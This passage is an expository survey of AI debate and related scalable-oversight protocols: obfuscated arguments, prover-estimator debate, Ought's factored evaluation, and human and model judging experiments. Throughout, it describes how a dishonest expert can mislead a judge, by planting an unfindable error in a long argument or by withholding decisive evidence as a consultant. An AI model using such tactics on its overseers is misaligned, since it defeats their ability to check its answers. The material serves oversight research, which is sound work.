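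The judge cannot solve this by rejecting every long argument that a knowledgeable opponent says contains an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. Checking a step rarely helps the judge tell the two apart, since every step in the sound argument is true and so is almost every step in the obfuscated one. The judge can either believe the opponent and reject both arguments or demand to see the error and accept both, and in either case an expert gains almost nothing by being right.

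Honest arguments about physics were also long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano give examples in which less than half of the argument already took around 30 claims. At the lowest level reached, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points (100 percent against 96). The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to favor the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

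A commenter on the post suggests letting the honest debater argue that the whole argument looks obfuscated. The reply is that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many physics problems and sensing that one approach will get messy. The judge can't check that feeling step by step, so the expert still can't show the judge that the argument is flawed.

### Why cross-examination does not expose it

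Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination to deal with ambiguity. A debater can make a vague statement early and later claim whichever meaning is convenient. If the opponent can question a copy of the debater from that earlier moment, a liar has to settle the details in advance or risk contradictory answers.

Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and Christiano brought in a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement. This gave debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they meant.

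Cross-examination catches a liar who keeps changing the story, but Dana can define every term, commit to all 1,024 statements and answer every question consistently. Settling these details helps the opponent only if the opponent can then find the false statement. Dana can't reveal which one it is under questioning because she doesn't know either.

Debaters with unlimited computing power could find the false step, and cross-examination would let debate settle even harder problems than those in PSPACE. For debaters with realistic limits, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own computing power. Doubly-efficient debate has a similar limit because it requires the first expert to write out the whole argument.

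The opposing expert may be unable to show where the flaw is even when the expert's reasoning is short. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a computation an AI can check in a few steps may be far too long to write out in steps that a person can check. The debaters could then explore only part of the long version, which brings back the problem of choosing the right part. Barnes and Christiano saw the same difficulty with human experts, who can justifiably be 90 percent confident in many more things than they can prove to a layperson.

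### Paying the opponent for well-placed doubt

The opponent of the 1,000-step argument knows that the conclusion is false and that each step has a 0.1 percent chance of containing the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate that rewards this kind of knowledge. The *prover*, Alice, answers the question and defends her answer. The *estimator*, Bob, only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong, so he no longer has to find the error in her argument.

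The debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She divides the claim into parts. An agreed rule determines whether the claim is true from which parts are true.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how they depend on one another.
5. The rule turns these into a new probability for the claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she earns the difference. If it moves the other way, she loses the difference.
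6. Alice chooses one part, and they return to step 2 with that part as the claim.

At the lowest level, a person judges the remaining claim, and this verdict replaces Bob's new probability. Alice also gets a small payment at the start, which is larger on average when Bob gives her answer a higher probability. Bob loses whatever Alice earns. The stakes increase each round, so the person's verdict counts most.

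For example, Alice can divide the 1,000-step argument into ten groups of 100 steps, then divide each group into ten groups of ten, and then into single steps. Bob knows that the conclusion is false and gives it a probability of 0. He gives each group of 100 steps a 90 percent chance of being entirely true and says that exactly one group contains an error. His probabilities still imply that the conclusion is false, so Alice earns nothing from the comparison.

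Whichever group Alice chooses, Bob gives each set of ten steps in it a 99 percent chance of being true and says that at most one set contains an error. The whole group then has a 90 percent chance of being true, as he said before. He gives each step in the set she chooses a 99.9 percent chance. Alice picks a step and a person judges it. If she called Bob's estimate too low, she earns 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, for an average of 0. She also averages 0 if she called it too high. Her starting payment is 0 because Bob rejected her answer. Under the original rules, she would have won 999 debates out of 1,000 with the same argument.

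This works only if Alice doesn't know more than Bob about where the error is. If she planted the error herself, she can lead the debate to the false step, say that 99.9 percent is too high, and earn 0.999 by exposing her own lie. So Bob's probabilities have to account for anything Alice could use against him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a Bob who can do this always exists, and that he needs only access to Alice's strategy and moderately more computing power than she has. His individual estimates may be wrong, but Alice can't predict well enough, on average, whether they are too high or too low.

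### Arguments that can tolerate a few errors

The rules also have to protect an honest Alice from a Bob who doubts true claims. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true and a dishonest Bob gives the same probabilities as before. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but only 0.001 off on any single step, so Alice can earn just 0.001 by correcting him at the end. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that small errors about the parts not add up to a large error about the whole.

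An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, even if the errors in different parts depend on one another. ρ equals the fractional block sensitivity that Li and colleagues use.

Suppose a drug has had 60 trials, 40 of them favorable, and the claim is that most trials favor it. The claim is false only if at least ten of the 40 favorable results are wrong. If Bob denies the claim, he must therefore give each favorable result, on average, at least a 25 percent chance of being wrong. Alice can then pick a result he doubts at least that much, and she earns at least 0.25 if a person confirms it. The argument is 4-stable, because a 1/4 probability of error in each favorable trial can make the conclusion certainly wrong.

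The 1,000-step argument is only 10-stable, so it doesn't meet this condition for ρ = 4, even when all of its steps are true. Each level has ten parts that must all be true, so a 10 percent chance of error in each part can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of times that Alice divides a claim. If she can answer every subquestion correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, an honest Alice earns an average of at least

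1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>

against any Bob. If she is sometimes dishonest, some Bob can limit her average reward, over all questions, to

(share of her answers that are right)/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η

where η is a margin that Bob can reduce by using more computing power. The limit holds even for unstable arguments, so Alice can't escape it with obfuscation. If she can find stable arguments for nearly all questions and η is small enough, she does best by answering nearly all of them correctly.

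With ρ = 4 and three divisions, an honest Alice is guaranteed 1/256, or about 0.004. Against the 1,000-step argument, a dishonest Bob would lose only 0.001, less than he would lose by being honest, so he does better to deny a true conclusion. Setting the rules for ρ = 10 removes this incentive, because an honest Bob would then lose only 0.0001. But the difference between honest and dishonest play becomes so small that training would need on the order of 10<sup>3</sup> debates to get a useful signal, about as many as there are steps to check. The protocol saves work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts.

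### True claims without a stable argument

For many true claims, such as those about contracts and mathematical proofs, experts may have only unstable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol will reject such arguments even if both experts know that the conclusion is true. They consider this the safe way to fail, because the protocol can't tell true conclusions from false ones when the arguments are unstable. Rejecting these arguments is safe for the judge, but it also trains the first expert to avoid true answers that it can defend only with an unstable argument.

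However, Alice needs only one stable argument, and she may be able to add evidence until she has one. For example, a programmer can supply enough tests that the case for the program doesn't depend on any one of them. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check and leaving less exact claims to prover-estimator debate. This helps only if experts can separate the two kinds of claim, and a research plan may depend on several uncertain judgments that all have to be right.

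If Bob is playing well, researchers can at least tell when the method is failing, even without knowing which of Alice's answers are right. Her average reward falls below a known level when she can't find stable arguments she can defend.

### Where to get a well-calibrated estimator

Training a good enough Bob may be harder than finding stable arguments. If honesty guarantees Alice only about 0.004, she can do better by lying when she can find final claims on which Bob's estimate is off by half a percentage point in a direction she can predict. Bob therefore has to be very accurate on the questions Alice chooses, not just right on average about ordinary questions.

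Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a Bob exists, but their proof doesn't provide a way to train him. It starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever Alice could tell his probabilities from the truth, the procedure adjusts them to remove that advantage. After a limited number of corrections, she can no longer tell the difference. But each correction requires the true answers, which the debate is supposed to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody can run this procedure.

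Their limit on Bob's size also grows quickly with the number of parts q, because he has to keep track of every combination of true and false parts. It includes the factor 2<sup>3q</sup>, which is about a billion for ten parts. For the 60 drug trials it is 2<sup>180</sup>, far beyond any computer. Bob may not need to be that large, since this is an upper limit and he needed only a simple rule in the 1,000-step example. But the guarantee is practical only when Alice divides claims into very few parts at a time.

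The theorem describes a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob chooses the best response to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy. If he hasn't, she may learn to exploit his errors instead of answering correctly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues more generally that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight.

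The theorem has been corrected. An earlier version defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others), and its main result contained an error. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the current authors, found the error and redefined stability using the separate probability of each subclaim.

Li and colleagues' 2026 protocol avoids much of the calibration problem, because Bob picks parts at random instead of estimating how likely each one is. His instructions also don't depend on Alice's strategy. The protocol's guarantee holds for each question, whereas the guarantee of prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable. But the protocol covers the same class of problems, so it doesn't help with true arguments that are fragile.

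Neither paper reports an experiment with language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest getting Bob's estimates from the probabilities a model gives to "true" and "false", or from how often it gives each answer when asked repeatedly. Elasky and colleagues' experiments don't test these protocols either, because their critics gave no probabilities. A harder test would need wrong answers that the critic can recognize but can't refute with one example.

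## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the source

In several experiments, researchers let the experts read a text or look at an image and hid it from the judge. An opponent can find it harder to refute a wrong answer about a story than a program that fails on some input, because readers may be sure what a character wanted even though no single sentence proves it.

To test whether a judge chooses correctly, researchers need questions that they know the answers to but the judge can't answer. Hiding the source text from the judge provides such questions, however clever the judge is. Irving and colleagues described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In 2018 most machine learning systems were still weaker than people, so experts who thought better than the judge were hard to find.

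Hiding a text from the judge reproduces only part of a gap in expertise. A judge who hasn't read a detective story can understand every sentence an expert quotes from it, whereas a judge of unfamiliar mathematics may not understand the decisive line even when shown it. The design also guarantees that the opponent knows more than the judge, while Elasky and colleagues found a useful advantage of this kind in only three of their pairings. The experiments therefore mainly test whether experts can convey what they know in a few lines and whether the judge believes the right expert.

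### Six questions and 650 characters

In Ought's 2019 factored evaluation experiments, a typical question was what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. An honest expert and a malicious expert each read the review and gave an answer. The malicious expert tried to trick the judge into accepting a wrong but plausible answer. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review, and could ask up to six questions before choosing an answer. The experts could lie about anything except quotations from the review and where they appeared in it.

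As usual in factored evaluation, each question went to a new judge. Suppose the experts disagree about whether the reviewer liked the album, and the judge asks for the harshest remark in the review. The honest expert quotes a sentence calling the songs lifeless, and the malicious one quotes a mild complaint about the cover. A second judge, who may ask six more questions, has to decide which answer is honest.

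Ought wanted to show that judges would consistently pick the honest answer, even against a very strong malicious expert, but had not done so by its October 2019 update. One obstacle was the size of the trees. If every judge asks all six questions, three levels contain 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 questions. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments and 42 subquestions for over two months without reaching a verdict on the original question. An unfinished tree provides no evidence about whether the method finds the truth.

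Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree to explore a single path through the tree and each defers to the other's answers everywhere else. Exploring three levels then takes three subquestions instead of 258. This makes the method much more like debate, and it has the same weakness, because the honest expert has to know which branch contains the flaw.

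Ought had also expected good strategies to emerge as participants played and received feedback. Many of the strategies that participants found suited only the particular rules or Pitchfork reviews. Ought concluded that a few people needed to work on strategies with full concentration, preferably with some background in probability and logic. It listed four that seemed promising but insufficient:

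- Split each answer into separate claims, and have the experts give evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better.
- Ask the experts how probable it is that each answer is better and which parts are likely to mislead, then ask for the evidence that should change the judge's mind most.
- Always ask what procedure to use to decide between the answers, and follow it.
- Have the experts write out a complete argument for each answer in a standard format, then check both arguments.

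The procedure strategy, which Ought credits to Christiano and William Saunders, illustrates why none of these is enough. A malicious expert will recommend a procedure that favors the wrong answer, so the judge still has to choose between two recommendations. The strategy helps only if a bad procedure is easier to recognize than a bad answer.

Participants also made simple mistakes, such as misreading a question, and one mistake low in the tree could let the malicious expert win. Ought planned to give the same subtask to several people and have them vote. If each person is right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 97 percent of the time. Voting helps less when voters tend to make the same mistakes, as model judges do.

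### One step of an argument at a time

After these difficulties, Ought decided to test simpler trees, with strategies that its staff had designed. In an experiment it reported in January 2020, Ought had an expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and write a claim, such as that the film "takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert had to be at least 90 percent confident that the claim was true or that it was false, and Ought treated that judgment as the correct answer.

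The same expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by building a *claim tree*, in which subclaims supported the main claim and quotations from the review supported each subclaim. An opponent who had also read the review could attack any step, but only by adding quotations.

Each judge was supposed to see only one step. Some judges saw the main claim, the subclaims and the opponent's quotations, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it. Ought accepted the main claim only if the judges found every step likely enough.

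At least four people judged each step, and Ought compared a percentile of their estimates with a threshold. When the percentile is low, the result depends on the most skeptical judges. If four judges say 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 percent, and the step fails if the threshold is higher than that.

For comparison, Ought also showed judges the claim alone (depth 0) and the claim with quotations but no subclaims (depth 1). The full trees (depth 2) averaged 4.2 steps. In total, Ought collected 2,722 judgments on arguments about 51 reviews. Judges who saw only the claim gave a median estimate of 50 percent that it was true, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of the 51 right.

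| What the judges evaluated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone (depth 0) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim with quotations (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Full claim tree (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

With the full trees, false claims were almost never accepted, but more than half of the true claims failed too. These are the most favorable figures, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping at least 80 percent of accepted claims true. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent, 12 of the 24 true claims and 9 of the 25 false ones were accepted using the full trees. An expert's gain from being right, the difference between these acceptance rates, falls from 38 to 14 percentage points.

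The result is so sensitive because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They were also generous, giving most steps an average above 50 percent even when the claim was false. Requiring every step to pass offsets some of this generosity but also rejects some sound arguments. If judges pass each sound step 90 percent of the time, independently, a sound argument with four steps passes about 66 percent of the time and one with twenty steps only 12 percent. Larger trees can improve accuracy, as Ought hoped, only if the smaller steps are much easier to judge, and the experiment did not show that even depth 2 was better than depth 1.

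Ought examined the 9 false claims that had passed under the 25th-percentile rule. In 8 of them, judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing, and in an overlapping set of 8, individual steps were too complicated. One of the claims was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, one of whom had finished college, but no passage short enough to quote made that clear.

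In another case, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement was spreading around the world despite China's ban on it. The subclaims mentioned the politics, the ban and the reviewer's excitement, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opponent could see this gap, but the rules left it no way to explain the problem because the review contained no sentence about what the reviewer was *not* glad about. Ought proposed letting opponents make claims of their own.

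Judges often rejected true claims because the evidence was spread across several sentences. One review described a decent woman enduring a series of small cruelties until she snapped. The whole passage gave a favorable impression of the film, but hardly any single sentence did. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees also contributed to 8 of the 12 rejections.

The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment, and they chose claims that suited small trees. Some judges of full trees also saw more text than the judges at depth 1. Wei Dai, commenting on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), later called the results not very conclusive and could find no newer report. The results suggest that judges who see only fragments can detect some bad arguments, but not reliably enough for their verdicts to serve as rewards.

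### Debating a hidden digit

In debate, one judge can read the whole exchange, so nobody has to combine verdicts on separate steps. In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested a version without words on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. They first trained a judge to recognize a digit from six randomly chosen nonzero pixels, which it did with 59.4 percent accuracy.

In the debate, an honest player and a liar saw the whole image. Each named a digit, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. After six pixels, the player whose digit the judge rated more likely won. The honest player won on 88.9 percent of the images. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy was 48.2 percent when the pixels were random and 85.2 percent when the players chose them in debate. Irving and colleagues counted an image as a win for the liar if any of the nine possible lies succeeded, so the gain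 does not come from reducing ten options to two.

The liar had to commit to one digit at the start. Without this requirement, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest player won only 74.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four. A liar who can change answers is much harder to beat, which supports the rule that experts should state their answers first.

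Most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected this happened because players could reveal only nonzero pixels, the ones that contain part of the digit. An honest player could have disproved an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have a line, but the rules did not allow it. Ought's opponents had the same problem with evidence that was missing from a review.

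### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

Debates in ordinary language at first gave discouraging results. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen paid writers read the stories and argued for a right or wrong answer in at most 500 characters, supported by up to three short passages. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger bonus if that answer was wrong.

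The judges were 194 online workers, who could look at the story for only 90 seconds. With the story alone, they were right 63 to 70 percent of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. Adding the selected passages from both sides raised this to 72 to 74 percent. Then adding the arguments lowered it to 68 to 72 percent.

One possible explanation was that the two arguments did not respond to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers added counterarguments. The 16 judges were the better half of an initial group and had five minutes for each judgment. They chose correctly 74.8 percent of the time without any arguments, 72.8 percent with the first arguments, and 72.2 percent with the counterarguments. The differences were not statistically significant.

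These experiments compared arguments plus passages with passages alone. In both conditions, judges had the evidence that each side considered best and could look up its context. The null results therefore show that the arguments added nothing to that evidence, but leave open whether an opponent helps a judge who would otherwise see only one side's evidence.

### Skilled debaters and a judge who never sees the story

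Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this by comparing debate with consultancy. They also used QuALITY stories, but the judge never saw the story and could continue the discussion for as many rounds as needed. They chose questions that required more than a sentence or two of context. The 19 participants, mostly undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as judges and experts.

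A debater could write 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted exact quotations, so the judge knew those words were in the story. A consultant had twice the space, which gave the judge the same amount of text per round in both conditions. The researchers assigned sides in both conditions.

With human experts, judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had run debates for months before adding consultancy, and the participants changed over that time.

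When GPT-4 played the experts, accuracy was 78 percent in debate and 80 percent in consultancy. GPT-4 was poor at both roles. It quoted less than half as much of the story as human debaters did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when the GPT-4 consultant defended a wrong answer, so an opponent had little to add. Human consultants defending wrong answers fooled judges 40 percent of the time.

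Accuracy hides how costly the remaining mistakes were. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends at 90 percent scores −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong. One who says 50 percent and stops at once scores −1. The average was −0.89 in human debates but between −1.24 and −1.16 in the other three conditions, where judges would have done better to give each answer 50 percent and not listen to the experts at all. They were too confident when they felt almost certain, and even in human debates they were right only 88 percent of the time when they claimed to be at least 95 percent sure.

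### Better debaters built from language models

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a gain with language models as experts. Debates about QuALITY stories lasted three rounds. The main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that could not see the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. A tool marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story's words exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

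The last column of the table gives the expert's gain from being right. When right and wrong answers are equally common, this gain equals twice the accuracy, minus 1.

| Experiment | No expert | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from being right, consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts and judges | – | 74% | 84% | 0.48 / 0.68 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 experts, human judges | – | 80% | 78% | 0.60 / 0.56 |
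| Khan and colleagues, model experts, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | 0.56 / 0.76 |
| Khan and colleagues, model experts and judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 0.08 / 0.52 |

The human judges in Khan and colleagues' main test worked on 47 questions and gave 953 judgments across the conditions. Being able to question the debaters between rounds let them steer the discussion toward what they were unsure about, but did not make them more accurate. More rounds did not help model judges either.

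Debate helped model judges so much partly because a consultant could easily fool them. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, the model judge believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time, which keeps accuracy near 50 percent when the consultant's side is assigned. The human judges were harder to fool, and debate added 10 points to their accuracy in the experiments by both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues.

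Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were, by changing the model and the number of candidate arguments it chose from. More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, because they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. The argument for debate predicts this result, which held even when different models picked the arguments and judged them. However, choosing the best of 16 arguments is weak optimization compared with training on thousands of verdicts. Khan and colleagues also warn that their models had been trained to be helpful and tended toward honesty, so the results may not apply to a deceptive model.

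### What verified quotations can settle

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by running debates in which GPT-4-Turbo could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to quotations lowered accuracy because it gave the expert with the wrong answer more opportunity to mislead. Parrish and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with people. Of the human judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey, 81 percent said they relied mostly on quotations.

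It also matters who chooses the quotations. Michael and colleagues' human consultants revealed more of the story than the debaters did, 5.8 percent compared with 3.5 percent, but the consultants' judges were less accurate. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and still leave out the decisive passage. In 52 percent of the wrong verdicts in these consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and in Khan and colleagues' experiment the figure was 74 percent. Judges could ask for contrary evidence, but when none came, they couldn't tell whether it didn't exist or the consultant was hiding it.

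An opponent can solve this problem by supplying the missing passage, but it has to find the right one. Khan and colleagues attributed 67 percent of the wrong verdicts in debate partly to the debater with the right answer choosing poor quotations, and Michael and colleagues found a similar fault in 46 percent. Both groups expect better debaters to make fewer of these mistakes, but Michael and colleagues point out that better debaters may also defend wrong answers better.

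Letting the experts quote the source can help the judge even when neither of them does. One of Parrish and colleagues' questions was about the main concern of an alien ship, and the wrong answer was that it was delivering its passengers to bounty hunters. The writer defending the right answer objected that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that, but if an opponent who has the whole story and wants to win can't quote a mention of them, the judge has good reason to believe the objection.

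Irving and colleagues used the same idea in their informal game about a photograph of a cat or a dog. Each player could reveal only one pixel but could describe any number of them. If Alice lies about a pixel's color, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he leaves it hidden, he concedes that she told the truth. The players can therefore discuss the photograph at length while revealing only a single pixel.

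Verifying a quotation shows only that the words are in the text. The phrase "rich kids" was in the film review, but it did not refer to high-school students. The opponent has to supply the context and sometimes doesn't have room. Khan and colleagues found that in 26 percent of the wrong verdicts in debate, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

A debate can fail completely if the judge has no way to verify anything. Irving and colleagues observed that it is useless to debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. Khan and colleagues limit their findings to cases in which debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without such evidence, an expert with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer is right, and the judge could not tell.

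Khan and colleagues suggest that debaters in other fields could use simulators or experimental data instead of quotations. They also note that a model may know things from its training that it can't easily cite. Even an exact quotation proves less outside fiction, because a scientific paper may be wrong, while what a story says about its characters is true by definition.

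## Experiments in which the judge sees everything

Suppose two experts debate the original price of a shirt that costs $40 after a 20 percent discount. One expert adds 20 percent back and answers $48. The opponent points out that a 20 percent discount on $48 would leave $38.40. The judge already had every number and only needed to see which calculation would test the answer. When a judge has all the evidence but lacks skill, an opponent can help only by improving the judge's reasoning.

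A judge who sees the whole problem can also answer without any expert, and may already be right 85 percent of the time, so debate has to meet a higher standard. Khan and colleagues' model judge, which couldn't see the story, was right 48 percent of the time on its own, so it had little accuracy to lose by listening to the experts. If the experts have to defend different answers, one of them will always be defending a wrong answer.

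### Mixed results in 2024

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran the first large comparison of this kind at Google DeepMind. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets and reduced every question to one right and one wrong option. In three sets they hid an article from the judge, as Khan and colleagues had done. In the other six the judge saw everything. Five of these were text only and covered mathematics, formal logic, college subjects, very hard science questions and common falsehoods. The sixth included images.

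Gemini 1.5 Pro played the experts, and four models took turns as judge. Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every kind of task. That was an easy comparison to win, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. Compared with the judge answering alone on the five text-only sets, debate did much less well:

- GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate (p = 0.037).
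- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the experts, also did better alone.

One p-value of 0.037 among several comparisons is weak evidence of a benefit. The researchers thought Gemma was too weak to learn from the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger expert to learn from. They considered the two judges of intermediate strength the most informative, and concluded that debate gave those judges a small advantage or none.

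Three rounds worked no better than one, and letting the experts choose the most persuasive of four drafts didn't help either. Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict lowered their accuracy or made no difference, perhaps because weak judges then trusted their own reasoning over the experts' better reasoning. Two years later, the judges in Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings almost always worked something out for themselves, so this problem may have been limited to the models of 2024.

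Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the expert defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the text-only sets, that answer was correct 84 percent of the time. Judges rejected far more of the expert's wrong answers in debate than in consultancy, but also more of its right ones. The weaker judges were less accurate overall in debate.

Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a worse reward, though. Suppose a judge accepts 95 percent of right answers and 80 percent of wrong ones in consultancy, but 85 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones in debate. If 84 of 100 answers are right, the judge gives 83 correct verdicts in consultancy and 81 in debate. But being right raises the expert's chance of acceptance by 45 percentage points in debate, compared with 15 in consultancy. Debate is therefore better for training the expert in this example, although consultancy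 is better for getting a single answer.

### Correcting some judges and misleading others

Let *a* be the judge's accuracy before the debate, *c* the share of wrong judges whom the debate corrects, and *m* the share of right judges whom it misleads. The change in accuracy is then

(1 − a)c − am

A judge who is more accurate before the debate has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to lose. When this initial accuracy *a* is 0.85, accuracy falls unless the debate is more than 5.7 times as likely to correct a wrong judge as to mislead a right one.

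An experiment on COVID-19 involved realistic values. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were skeptical of them. GPT-4o played the experts, who argued for three rounds while the judge asked questions. The experts could cite reference sources, so they had some evidence that the judges lacked.

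Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent in debate and went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent in consultancy. Among participants with mainstream views, debate and consultancy corrected wrong judges about equally often, 43 and 42 percent of the time by the published counts. But debate misled 13 percent of the judges who were initially right, compared with 36 percent in consultancy. For these participants, the second expert helped almost entirely by keeping the first from misleading them. Skeptical participants improved in both conditions, and debate's advantage over consultancy was not significant for them (p = 0.2).

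With *c* = 0.43 and *m* = 0.13, a judge who starts at 64 percent gains about 7 points, while one who starts at 85 percent would lose about 5. The break-even point is about 76 percent. These rates will differ between judges, but arguments of the same quality can help a poor judge and harm a good one.

Judges remained overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and always saying 50 percent gives a score of 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 in consultancy and 0.231 in debate, which is only slightly better than always saying 50 percent.

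### People improved and most models did not

In October 2026, Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues reported a larger set of experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. In one pair, the true statement is that US policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one is that it concerned only exploratory research. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed is likely to believe the false statement.

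Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy wrote three speeches of at most 100 words. Carro and colleagues sorted the human judges by their general beliefs, so that about half began with a true belief about the topic and half with a false one. Their analysis covers 507 human decisions, each by a person who saw only one session, and more than 75,000 model decisions. The model judges in the table had no assigned beliefs.

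| Judge | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
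| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 0.041 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

The human result is weaker than a gain of 16 points suggests. The judges began below 50 percent, so a debate that left them guessing would have raised their accuracy by almost 9 points. The percentages correspond to 38 of 92 judges being right before the debate and 53 after it, and in a sample this small, a final accuracy of 57.6 percent is not reliably better than guessing. The consultancy group also started 10 points higher than the debate group and finished 9 points lower. Debate moved judges toward the right answer, but the experiment gives only a rough estimate of how accurate their final verdicts are.

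Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The relevant facts were probably in the model judges' training data, so those judges started with high accuracy and had little to gain, while the human judges hadn't met these facts before. If this is right, the result with human judges belongs partly with the experiments on hidden stories, because the experts knew facts that the judges didn't, even though no text was hidden. The result is then weaker evidence about whether an opponent can improve a judge's reasoning.

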